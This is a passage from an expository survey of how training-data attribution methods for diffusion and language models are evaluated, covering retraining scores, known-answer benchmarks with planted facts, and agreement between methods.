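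Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, replaced the loss with other functions that had no theoretical justification. One was the squared size of the model's prediction, which is the loss with the true noise replaced by zero. The resulting method, D-TRAK, raised the LDS from 0.24 to 0.34 for held-out images and from 0.16 to 0.26 for generated ones, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with gradients from 100 noise levels. They also tried a range of mixtures of the two functions, and the one that corresponds to the correct loss had the lowest LDS.

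Noise in the retrained models can't easily explain D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK. Both methods are tested against the same retrained models, so for any one query the noise shrinks both expected correlations by the same factor. D-TRAK was also better at finding training images whose removal changes what the model generates. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained, and generated images again from the same random starting points. The median similarity between old and new images, measured with an image-recognition model on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.88 for D-TRAK and 0.94 for TRAK. They concluded that theoretical assumptions may lead to worse attribution methods when the loss is not convex, and said they had no satisfactory explanation for D-TRAK's advantage.

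*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) compared TRAK and D-TRAK with influence functions that approximate the curvature matrix differently. TRAK approximates this matrix using the gradients of the loss, so changing the loss also changes the matrix. An approximation based on the model's predictions, which doesn't use the true noise, has better theoretical support. Influence functions using this approximation reached an LDS of 0.27 on the two-class data, compared with 0.21 for D-TRAK and 0.10 for TRAK. They also scored highest on full CIFAR-10 and on a collection of paintings. A method that follows the theory more closely thus outperformed D-TRAK, which weakens D-TRAK's success as an argument against the theory. D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK remains unexplained, because D-TRAK changes the gradients of the query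 and the training examples as well as the matrix, and any of these changes could be responsible.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also note that D-TRAK's changes were selected for their effect on the LDS. D-TRAK's success on several datasets and in the removal test suggests that the changes did more than overfit to one benchmark, but its performance depends heavily on the damping constant. The scores above use the best value of that constant. With a default value, D-TRAK's LDS on the two-class data fell from 0.21 to 0.001, while that of the better-motivated influence functions fell only from 0.27 to 0.26. Finding the best value requires retraining models, which attribution is supposed to make unnecessary, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as too computationally demanding for practical applications. For most users, the score at default settings is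 therefore more relevant.

The removal test separated the two methods much less clearly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the top 2% of the two-class data and measured how much the loss on generated images rose. The increase was 0.0030 for their influence functions and 0.0029 for D-TRAK, with standard errors of about 0.0006. Removing a random 2% raised the loss by 0.0019, so most of the increase depended little on which images a method chose.

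Influence functions for the wrong quantity can make better predictions than those for the right one, and a better curvature matrix does not solve this problem with the theory. People who ask about copyright usually want to know how the training data affected the probability of generating a particular image. That probability is hard to calculate, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to predict changes in a standard lower bound on its logarithm. On the two-class data, influence functions for the bound itself had an LDS of 0.14, while influence functions for the training loss predicted changes in the bound with an LDS of 0.27. The bound and the loss add up the same errors at different noise levels but weight them differently. Scores computed at noisier levels often predicted changes at less noisy levels well, sometimes better than scores for the correct level did, and nobody has fully explained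 why.

The predictions were also biased. Influence functions often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but removal nearly always raised it. This bias doesn't affect the LDS, because a rank correlation stays the same if every prediction is too low by the same amount.

Low scores in these experiments can reflect seed noise rather than a bad method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how well a single retraining on each subset predicts the average over several seeds, and the LDS was 0.50 on the two-class data, 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on the paintings. The value for the paintings implies that seed noise had up to about 20 times the variance of the subset effects. They also found that, with enough training data, the probability of a generated image hardly changed whichever half of the data they removed. In that case, the LDS scores how well a method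 ranks subsets whose differences are too small to matter to an artist or a court, and a method could rank them perfectly without having found any image that the output depends on.

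## Tests in which the responsible training examples are known in advance

Correcting for seed noise reduces the number of models a retraining test needs, but few organisations could retrain a model with billions of parameters even ten times. For such models, researchers usually build tests with known answers. They add particular examples to the training data, check that the model has learned from them, and see whether an attribution method ranks those examples above the rest.

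Psychometricians validate tests in a similar way, using what they call known-groups evidence. A school could check whether its word problems measure algebra skill by giving them to pupils who have passed an algebra course and pupils who have never taken one. If both groups got the same marks, that would be strong evidence against the test. If the algebra pupils did better, that would be weaker evidence for it, because those pupils are probably also older and better readers. A known-answer test of attribution has the same weakness whenever the responsible examples differ from the others in some way besides their influence.

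### Mislabelled and inserted examples

In the oldest design, a researcher flips the labels of some training images, trains the model, and ranks all the training examples by self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also the query. A model can often reproduce a wrong label only by memorising that example, so removing the example should change its own loss a lot. Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

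In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods on this test and on leave-one-out retraining. For neural networks, seven methods beat chance at finding the flipped labels, but none beat chance at predicting leave-one-out effects. Noise in the retraining may explain the second result. Even so, a method can evidently pass the label test without having been shown to predict the effect of removing an example.

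Gradient cosine was one of the two methods that failed to find the flipped labels, because it scales every gradient to length one and so gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1. With a plain dot product, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient, and a wrong label tends to produce a large loss and a long gradient. Methods that are sensitive to gradient size therefore do better on the label test, but that sensitivity is a fault when the query is a different example. The test also covers only an example's effect on itself, while explaining an output requires knowing the effect on another query.

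Researchers can instead insert examples that teach the model a recognisable behaviour. *DATE-LM* mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and used other unsafe examples as queries. Models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the harmless conversations alone, so the inserted examples had an effect as a group, but it is an assumption that each one contributed. Attribution methods are scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if all the inserted examples rank above the harmless ones.

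Comparing the model's internal states scored 0.99 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers added harmless examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as dangerous requests followed by refusals, the score fell to 0.59. The score for LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. The score for WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses only the text, stayed at about 0.82. Much of the original success must have come from recognising the style of unsafe conversations.

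For image generators, the inserted example can be a single picture. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tests of this kind alongside those for language models. The researcher fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a chosen exemplar, generates new images with it, and checks where the attribution method ranks the exemplar among other training images. Because the exemplar usually looks like the output, a high rank shows influence only if the method would not have ranked it highly for that resemblance alone. Generalising from the result also requires assuming that a picture the model studied on its own, at the end of training, has the same kind of influence as one picture among millions.

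### Tracing a fact to the documents that state it

Most known-answer tests for language models use facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) hid a name in each of a set of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 to fill the gap. The sentences came with annotations of the facts they state. Each query expresses one of these facts in a template sentence, and the correct answers are all the training sentences that state that fact.

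They measured success with mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall at 10. To compute MRR, the researcher divides one by the rank of the first correct document for each query, then averages over queries. A query whose first correct document is in fourth place scores 0.25. Recall at 10 is the share of all the correct documents that appear in the top ten. Some later papers use the same name for the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top ten, which is easier to score well on.

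A high MRR shows influence only if the model learned the fact from those sentences. Akyürek and colleagues therefore kept only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. This filter is a weak guarantee, because mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have needed only a little fine-tuning to produce the answer. A model can also infer a fact from a related one. Akyürek and colleagues point out that it could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

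BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, performed best, with an MRR of 0.78, even though it does not use the model. TracIn reached 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and, surprisingly, 0.62 with checkpoints from the original training. The original model could not yet answer these queries, so its gradients could at most indicate what it might learn from the sentences. Evidently, a method can find the right documents without detecting any effect they had on the model.

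The order reversed on invented facts. Akyürek and colleagues made up 5,000 entities, each with four spellings such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", to make word matching less useful. TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00 and BM25 had 0.88. To save computation, they ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, always including the correct ones, which inflates the gradient methods' scores. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that their version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 on a small candidate set but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

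*DATE-LM* handles shared words differently. It changes names in the supporting documents to related but wrong ones, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so the model learns a false fact whose source is known. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method ranked 63% of the correct documents in its top 50, against 31% for BM25. Comparing internal states, which only measures resemblance, also found 63%, so the gradients gave no advantage over it.

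The software library Bergson includes a similar test for models too large to retrain many times. Quirke and colleagues supply a set of synthetic facts, a generator for more, and a command that reports MRR and recall for documents that logically imply the queried fact. They accurately describe the test as a proxy, since it scores logical support and doesn't measure a document's effect on the model.

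### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody could tell why BM25 won on some and lost on others. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary the conditions separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on facts that exist nowhere else, so the model can have learned them only from the documents provided.

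One task teaches functions that always return the same value. Both the function's name and its value are tokens the model has never seen. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query such as "The output of f(67) is" uses a phrase and a range of inputs that never occur in these documents. The other task teaches sorting rules. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

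Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. In the function task, they could also add one distractor for every real document. A distractor is a single line with exactly the same format and answer as the query, but about a different function. They trained three models for each setting and checked that the models had learned the facts. They excluded the setting with one document per sorting rule because the models answered only 55% of questions correctly, barely above chance. They measured success by recall at *N*, the share of a fact's *N* documents that appear in the top *N* places.

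With 50 facts and no distractors, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to fifty reduced TRAK's recall from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero. The number of facts generally mattered less, although EK-FAC's recall dropped from 0.67 to 0.22 between 50 and 100 facts with ten documents each.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to dilution. A document's score is a sum or average over its tokens, but only a few of the roughly 250 tokens in a document state the answer. The other tokens' scores are mostly noise with respect to the query, and there are enough of them to obscure the useful scores.

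The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient satisfies

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once a model has learned the fact, it predicts the answer token confidently. If the token's probability *p* is 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* leaves only 1% of its gradient, while an arbitrary word with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80%. The tokens that taught the model the fact therefore contribute least to the gradient.

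The first proposed remedy is to compute the document's gradient from the negative log-odds, the expression on the right, which removes the factor. The second is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting with distractors, a plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Using the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The next table gives recall with 50 facts, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. TrackStar is a gradient method that Chang and colleagues developed for large models.

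| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, standard | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient dot product, both changes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar, standard | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| TrackStar, both changes | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

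The gains average 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, and the diagnosis is convincing for the function task. The sorting rules remain hard for every gradient method. BM25 does well throughout because each fact has distinctive words, so a good score on the benchmark does not show that a method does more than match words.

Some of the failures also have explanations other than irrelevant tokens. The distractors are about 12 tokens long, so averaging over the whole document gives them an advantage over documents twenty times as long. With log-odds, replacing the average with a sum raised the dot product's recall on distractors from 0.05 to 0.85 without discarding any tokens. The comparison between different numbers of documents per fact is also confounded by repetition, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps nearly constant. With 50 facts, the models trained on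 each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were fifty.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark treats the documents that state the fact as the responsible ones, but they may not have the most influence. When fifty documents state a fact, removing one may change almost nothing, as with duplicated examples, so a perfect measure of leave-one-out effects could fail to rank it above an unrelated document. A distractor trains the model to give the right answer token in exactly the format of the query. Removing it could therefore lower the probability of the correct answer, yet the benchmark counts a high score for it as an error.

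### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether the documents that state a fact are the ones that influence a model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus of 365 million passages and used 5,415 facts as queries. Since they could not retrain this model repeatedly, they measured influence with a one-step test they call tail-patching.

1. Retrieve a method's ten highest-ranked passages for a query.
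2. Starting from the finished model, take a single training step on one of these passages, with the settings used in the original training.
3. Record how much the probability of the correct answer changes, then return to the finished model and repeat for the next passage.
4. Average the changes over the ten passages and all the queries.

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 against 0.34 for TrackStar. But one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. Chang and colleagues also tried the Wikipedia sentences from fact tracing, where annotations identify the correct documents. A training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar retrieved.

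Many of TrackStar's passages support the answer indirectly. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu G. Mariam. The model may have based its answer on the first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other passages just repeat the answer many times, and a few have no visible connection to the query, such as a page about a comics podcast that TrackStar ranked first for a query about Cadillac's origins in Detroit.

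Like other tests that start from the finished model, the one-step test measures sensitivity, which can be small for a sentence stating a fact the model has already learned. This could explain part of the low figure for the annotated sentences. TrackStar also computes its scores from gradients of the same finished model, so its method resembles the criterion. The two are not identical, though, since a plain gradient dot product raised the probability by only 0.04 points. Li and colleagues used the one-step test to evaluate LoRIF on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where repeated retraining was impractical. The higher scores they reported at that scale are evidence about the finished model's sensitivity, and only indirectly about where its answers came from.

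Retraining gives stronger evidence. Park and colleagues found that BM25 identifies the annotated sentences far better than TRAK, but that removing TRAK's top-ranked sentences and retraining lowers accuracy more than removing BM25's. Yu and colleagues repeated this comparison with better controls. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, with 11,522 annotated training examples in total. For each method, they removed the same number of examples, selected using that method, then retrained and compared the result with models retrained on all the data.

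| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's choice, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK's choice, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC's choice, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's choice, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15 |

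Removing every document that states the facts reduced performance by only 9 points, with a standard error of 3. The central assumption of fact tracing is therefore wrong for this model and dataset, and a method with perfect recall would have found documents that the model mostly did not need. A likely reason is that mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so fine-tuning taught it less about the facts than about how to give answers of the required kind. The last column fits this explanation, because removing the examples chosen by the gradient methods also reduced performance on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, although by only about a third as much. These methods seem to find examples that teach a type of answer as well as examples specific to one fact.

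BM25 or another search method is therefore better for finding evidence that a model's claim is true, because a passage about a namesake doesn't support the claim. Finding out why the model makes the claim requires a gradient method, and some of that method's best results will probably look irrelevant.

### From planted facts to ordinary data

Known-answer tests are most useful for exposing failures. If a model has demonstrably learned an invented fact from a single document, a method that ranks that document no higher than chance has failed to trace the fact to its source. A poor result with fifty documents per fact is weaker evidence against the method, for the reason already given, and a poor result on a real fact could mean that the model learned it from other documents.

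Passing such a test supports a method only to the extent that the test rules out other explanations for the result. Researchers can easily check whether text similarity explains it by running BM25 on the same documents and by applying the attribution method to the model before it learned the facts. If the method still finds the planted documents in that earlier model, it is responding to their text rather than to what the model learned from them. Removing the planted documents and retraining once or twice would confirm that they matter as a group, and would take far less compute than the hundreds of training runs behind a linear datamodeling score.

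Success on planted facts may not carry over to ordinary data. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, the models that learned 50 facts were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times at the end of their training. This changed them drastically, and the three that Yu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, lost 16 to 30 percentage points. The queries also have one-token answers. By contrast, the model in Chang and colleagues' study was trained on each web passage only twice, and its knowledge of a common fact may come from thousands of passages.

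Yu and colleagues tested both proposed remedies for dilution on the real Wikipedia sentences. Switching to log-odds helped every method they retrained with, and increased the drop in accuracy for TRAK from 8 points to 40. With log-odds in use, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction, although it had been essential for a perfect score on the invented functions with distractors.

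## Whether methods agree with each other, and what else their scores track

Most models are too large to retrain repeatedly, and most of the outputs people ask about don't come from planted facts, so the easiest remaining check on an attribution method is to see whether its scores agree with those of a second method. But two methods can agree because they have the same bias, such as favouring documents that share words with the query. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s and worked out which correlations would reveal it.

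### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

When pupils in one study rated each other's character, their honesty ratings correlated at 0.74 with their courtesy ratings. A word-association test was meant to measure the same traits, but its honesty scores correlated at only 0.12 with the pupils' honesty ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, took these figures from data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each classmate much more than honesty.

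Campbell and Fiske argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and that separating the two requires measuring several traits by several methods. They put the correlations between these measurements in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The same table can be built for data attribution, with queries as the traits and attribution methods as the methods. Each entry is then the correlation between two sets of attribution scores across training examples. The example below uses invented numbers and two unrelated queries, such as a question about a Dutch writer and a request to fix some code.

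| | Method A, query 1 | Method A, query 2 | Method B, query 1 | Method B, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, query 1 | (0.90) | | | |
| Method A, query 2 | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Method B, query 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Method B, query 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which a researcher can estimate by repeating a method with new seeds. The convergent evidence is the correlation of 0.30 between two methods scoring the same query. Campbell and Fiske require this value to be well above zero and higher than the 0.20 found when both the method and the query differ. They also require it to exceed the 0.70 found when one method scores two different queries, but it is far lower. Finally, they require the correlations between queries to follow the same pattern under every method, which takes at least three queries to check.

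If each score is a sum of independent parts, the matrix also gives the size of each part. All four sets of scores share 0.20 of their variance. The method accounts for another 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 across queries, while the query accounts for only 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 across methods. Random error accounts for 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 is specific to each combination of method and query. The scores mostly reflect the method, even though their reliabilities alone would make them look excellent.

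Attribution differs from personality testing because some training examples really do affect many outputs, so a method's scores for unrelated queries should correlate to some extent. Adding retraining to the matrix as another method can show how much. If the true effects on the two queries also correlate at 0.70, method A should give them similar scores. The CIFAR-10 retraining bank that Vary and colleagues released covers 2,000 queries, so researchers could make this comparison without training any new models.

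Noise can distort the correlation between two methods' scores. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original procedure for lacking significance tests and using raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error. Attribution scores can be very noisy. For example, *f-INE* (2025) reports large differences in the same example's score between training runs that shuffled the data differently. Two methods that each have a reliability of 0.50 can't be expected to correlate above 0.50, even if they measure the same thing. Noise can also raise a correlation when both sets of scores come from one training run, so a fair matrix should compare scores from separate runs.

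A single entry in the matrix is hard to interpret. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one method's scores for two sets of harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.72 when one of the sets included harmless prompts. The paper presents the higher figure as evidence of stability, but it could also come from method variance. Only applying a second method to the same prompts could distinguish the two.

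### Twelve methods on the same documents

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, which produced 35 fine-tuned models. The datasets cover general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each fine-tuned model, they compared the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen documents.

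| Source of information | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Plain gradients, gradients scaled to length one, gradients adjusted as the Adam optimiser would adjust them, gradients multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| The model's internal states | State at the last token, average state over all tokens, summary of the attention patterns |
| Embeddings from a separate model | Two embedding models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families |
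| Shared words | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

They measured agreement in three ways. Each method turns a document into a list of numbers, so they first asked whether two methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar. This comparison doesn't involve the scores for any particular query. Next, they computed the rank correlation between two methods' scores for each query and averaged it over queries. For the third measure, which they call cross-method predictability, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and recorded which document in each pair the second method ranked higher. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs to predict the higher-ranked document from the difference between the first method's scores, and measured its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

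Methods mostly agreed about which documents are similar only when they belonged to the same family, meaning that they use the same source of information. Predictability followed the same pattern, with accuracy consistently above 0.75 only within families (guessing would give 0.50). The only cross-family pairs above 0.65 combined an embedding method with a word-overlap method. When Schoenegger and Roth grouped the methods into trees by their level of agreement, the trees were similar across models and datasets, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.80. The families therefore don't seem to be specific to one model or task.

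Rank correlations were much lower. Only the two embedding methods had high rank correlations. Other methods from the same family often ranked the documents differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Even within a family, one method's scores sometimes predicted another's poorly. On general instructions, the Adam-adjusted gradients predicted the Hessian-adjusted scores with an accuracy of about 0.56, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other tasks.

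An earlier study found considerably higher correlations overall than Schoenegger and Roth did. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, used the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and the logical relation between pairs of sentences. They correlated the methods' scores for 500 training examples, averaged over 100 queries. Influence functions agreed closely with the plain gradient dot product, which leaves out the Hessian, and the versions that normalise the gradients agreed closely with each other. Gradient methods correlated only modestly with methods that compare the model's internal states. Schoenegger and Roth also found more agreement among gradient methods than between families of methods.

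Both studies correlated different methods' scores on the same query, but neither reported how strongly one method's scores for a query correlate with its scores for an unrelated query. Without that comparison, readers cannot rule out that even a high correlation between methods comes from examples that both methods rank highly for every query.

### High accuracy without correlation

Schoenegger and Roth report that the scores from plain and Hessian-adjusted gradients had negligible rank correlation on average, yet one method's scores predicted the other's pairwise rankings with high accuracy. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. They suggest that this explains why methods from different families often perform similarly in applications.

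This explanation doesn't work for a single query, because two methods can't agree on most pairs if their rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two methods with a Kendall's correlation of τ put a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order. If τ is zero, that share is half, as it would be by chance.

The likely reason for the combination is the logistic regression. It has one input, the difference between the first method's scores, and no intercept. It can therefore learn only one useful thing about a query, which is whether to predict the first method's order or the reverse of it. Ignoring ties and small errors from fitting, its accuracy is

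$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An average accuracy of 0.75 thus implies that |τ| averages about 0.5. If τ itself averages about zero, it must be strongly positive in some cases and strongly negative in others. As an extreme example, if two methods rank the documents identically for one query and in reverse order for another, the average correlation is zero, but the accuracy is 100% on both queries.

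This is an inference from the formula, and Schoenegger and Roth don't report the signs for individual queries. Their appendices give results by task and by model, and the overall averages combine these, so the reversals could also happen between tasks or models. A minus sign missing from one method's formula would not explain the result, because it would make the average correlation strongly negative. Reversals would also be surprising in theory, because a properly inverted Hessian with damping stretches or shrinks directions but doesn't flip them. Publishing τ for each query would show whether the reversals are real, and perhaps whether they come from a numerical problem.

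Whether two methods rank documents in the same order matters to anyone who wants to replace one with another that needs less compute. If the order reverses unpredictably from query to query, then for some queries the documents that one method ranks as most helpful are the ones the other ranks as most harmful. A researcher could correct for this only by running the method being replaced on a few documents for every query. Being able to predict one method's scores from the other's, apart from the direction of the ranking, is therefore weaker support for substituting one for the other than it appears.

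### Agreement among related methods

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, where agreement between two procedures moves from reliability toward validity as the procedures become less alike. By this standard, a high correlation between a gradient dot product and an influence function is mostly evidence of reliability, because the two methods are similar. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found gradient methods that agreed with each other but not with leave-one-out retraining.

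As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the variance in each of two methods' scores comes from true influence, 60% from an error they share, and 20% from errors of their own. The methods correlate at 0.80 with each other, but each correlates at only √0.20 ≈ 0.45 with true influence. Averaging their scores raises that correlation only to 0.47, because it reduces the separate errors but leaves the shared error in place.

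The two embedding methods in Schoenegger and Roth's study had the highest agreement on scores, but neither uses the fine-tuned model, so their agreement alone can't be evidence of influence. It shows that the two embedding models give similar measures of how closely texts resemble each other.

Disagreement between methods can also be misleading, because methods with only modestly correlated rankings can find sets of examples with similar effects. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested eight such methods on 50 sentiment queries. For each query and method, they removed the 500 top-ranked training examples and retrained the model. The probability of the original prediction fell by an average of 0.43 to 0.54, depending on the method, compared with 0.02 for random removal. Many different sets may support the same prediction, or all the methods may have mainly selected examples with the predicted label,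 which random removal doesn't control for.

### Examples that top every list

Gradient size is one of the best-documented properties other than influence that attribution scores track. The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A typical training image whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient scores 0.9, while a mislabelled image whose gradient has length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5. The mislabelled image will probably outrank typical images for many other queries too.

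Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often influence functions pick the same training images for different test images. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. If each list had been drawn at random from the 50,000 training images, about 31,600 different images would have appeared. The model gave the listed images' labels an average probability of 0.51, so many of the images were probably unusual or mislabelled.

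Their alternative, also called RelatIF, asks which example changes the query's loss most for a given amount of change in the model as a whole. One version divides the influence score by the square root of the example's influence on itself:

$$\text{relative score}(z, z_q) = \frac{\text{score}(z, z_q)}{\sqrt{\text{score}(z, z)}}$$

In RelatIF, an example with a large general effect has a large denominator, so it ranks highly only for queries that it affects more than that general effect would suggest. With RelatIF, the lists contained 26,430 different images on average, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.93.

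Some of the outliers that influence functions rank highly do have large effects on the whole model. Barshan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on MNIST, where influence functions are usually accurate, and removed the top training example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions changed the parameters and the training losses about ten times as much as removing those chosen by RelatIF. The single deletion that would change an output most may therefore be the same outlier for many queries. RelatIF instead selects examples that are specific to a query, which is often what people want from an explanation.

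In other experiments, some methods' rankings depended almost entirely on gradient size rather than on the query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training examples as queries and checked whether each method ranked the identical example first. On the sentiment data, influence functions and the plain dot product did so for 0.01% of the examples, about the same as random guessing among 6,920 examples. Both chose examples with very large gradients whatever the query was. The versions that normalise the gradients succeeded for about 96%. A ranking that performs at chance on this test contains little information about the query, even though an example need not be the greatest influence on itself.

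In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with images, text and tables. They tested whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. The average success rate was 0.37 for influence functions, 0.70 for the gradient dot product and 0.996 for gradient cosine. They recommend gradient cosine for explanations that show users similar examples.

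Their class test is weak evidence about influence, however, because the success of gradient cosine is partly built into its formula. For a logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\cos(\nabla L(z), \nabla L(z')) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the labels. Two examples with the same label always have a cosine of zero or more between these differences, while examples with different labels can have a negative one. Gradient cosine therefore favours examples from the same class even if the most influential example belongs to another class. Normalising also discards real differences in how much examples affect the model, so it can make a score more specific to the query while making it worse at predicting the effect of removal.

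### Templates, shared words and length

Schoenegger and Roth also looked for what made methods agree or disagree on individual documents. They chose four methods representing the families and compared the five nearest neighbours each found for the same document, 60 comparisons in all. BM25 often matched documents because they repeated the same instructions or the same template for describing a persona. In mathematics and programming, gradient methods often matched the form of an answer. For one programming document, every neighbour that BM25 and the plain gradients found had a bare block of code as its answer, but only one neighbour was relevant to solving the problem.

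Some matches on form may reflect real influence. Documents about unrelated problems could teach a model to reply with only a block of code. Gradient and embedding methods also grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. These have little in common as topics, but both may teach the model when to give a set reply. Schoenegger and Roth selected documents with the most or the least overlap between neighbours and did no retraining, so their observations suggest which properties to test for but don't show how common the problem is.

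Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed such a test. They choose a property, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself", and train two GPT-2-type models, one with the sentences that contain it and one with all of those sentences removed from the training data. They keep only the queries for which the behaviour disappears in the second model, then check whether three gradient methods rank the removed sentences highly.

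A useful part of their design is a score that compares two nearly identical queries:

$$\Delta(z) = \text{score}(z, \text{correct sentence}) - \text{score}(z, \text{incorrect sentence})$$

For example, the correct sentence might be "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect one "The boy hurt herself". Training examples about boys or injuries should influence both, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of the topic and the shared words. It doesn't remove the effect of a training example's gradient size, because a large gradient multiplies whatever difference remains. Sindlinger and colleagues deal with that by normalising the gradients.

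They found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the target property, and that the kind of relevance varied with the setting. Examples without the property may still be ranked correctly because, as they acknowledge, models may learn some grammar by generalising from related constructions, which would then have real influence. But their results show that a high score for a query about some property does not necessarily mean that the training example has that property.

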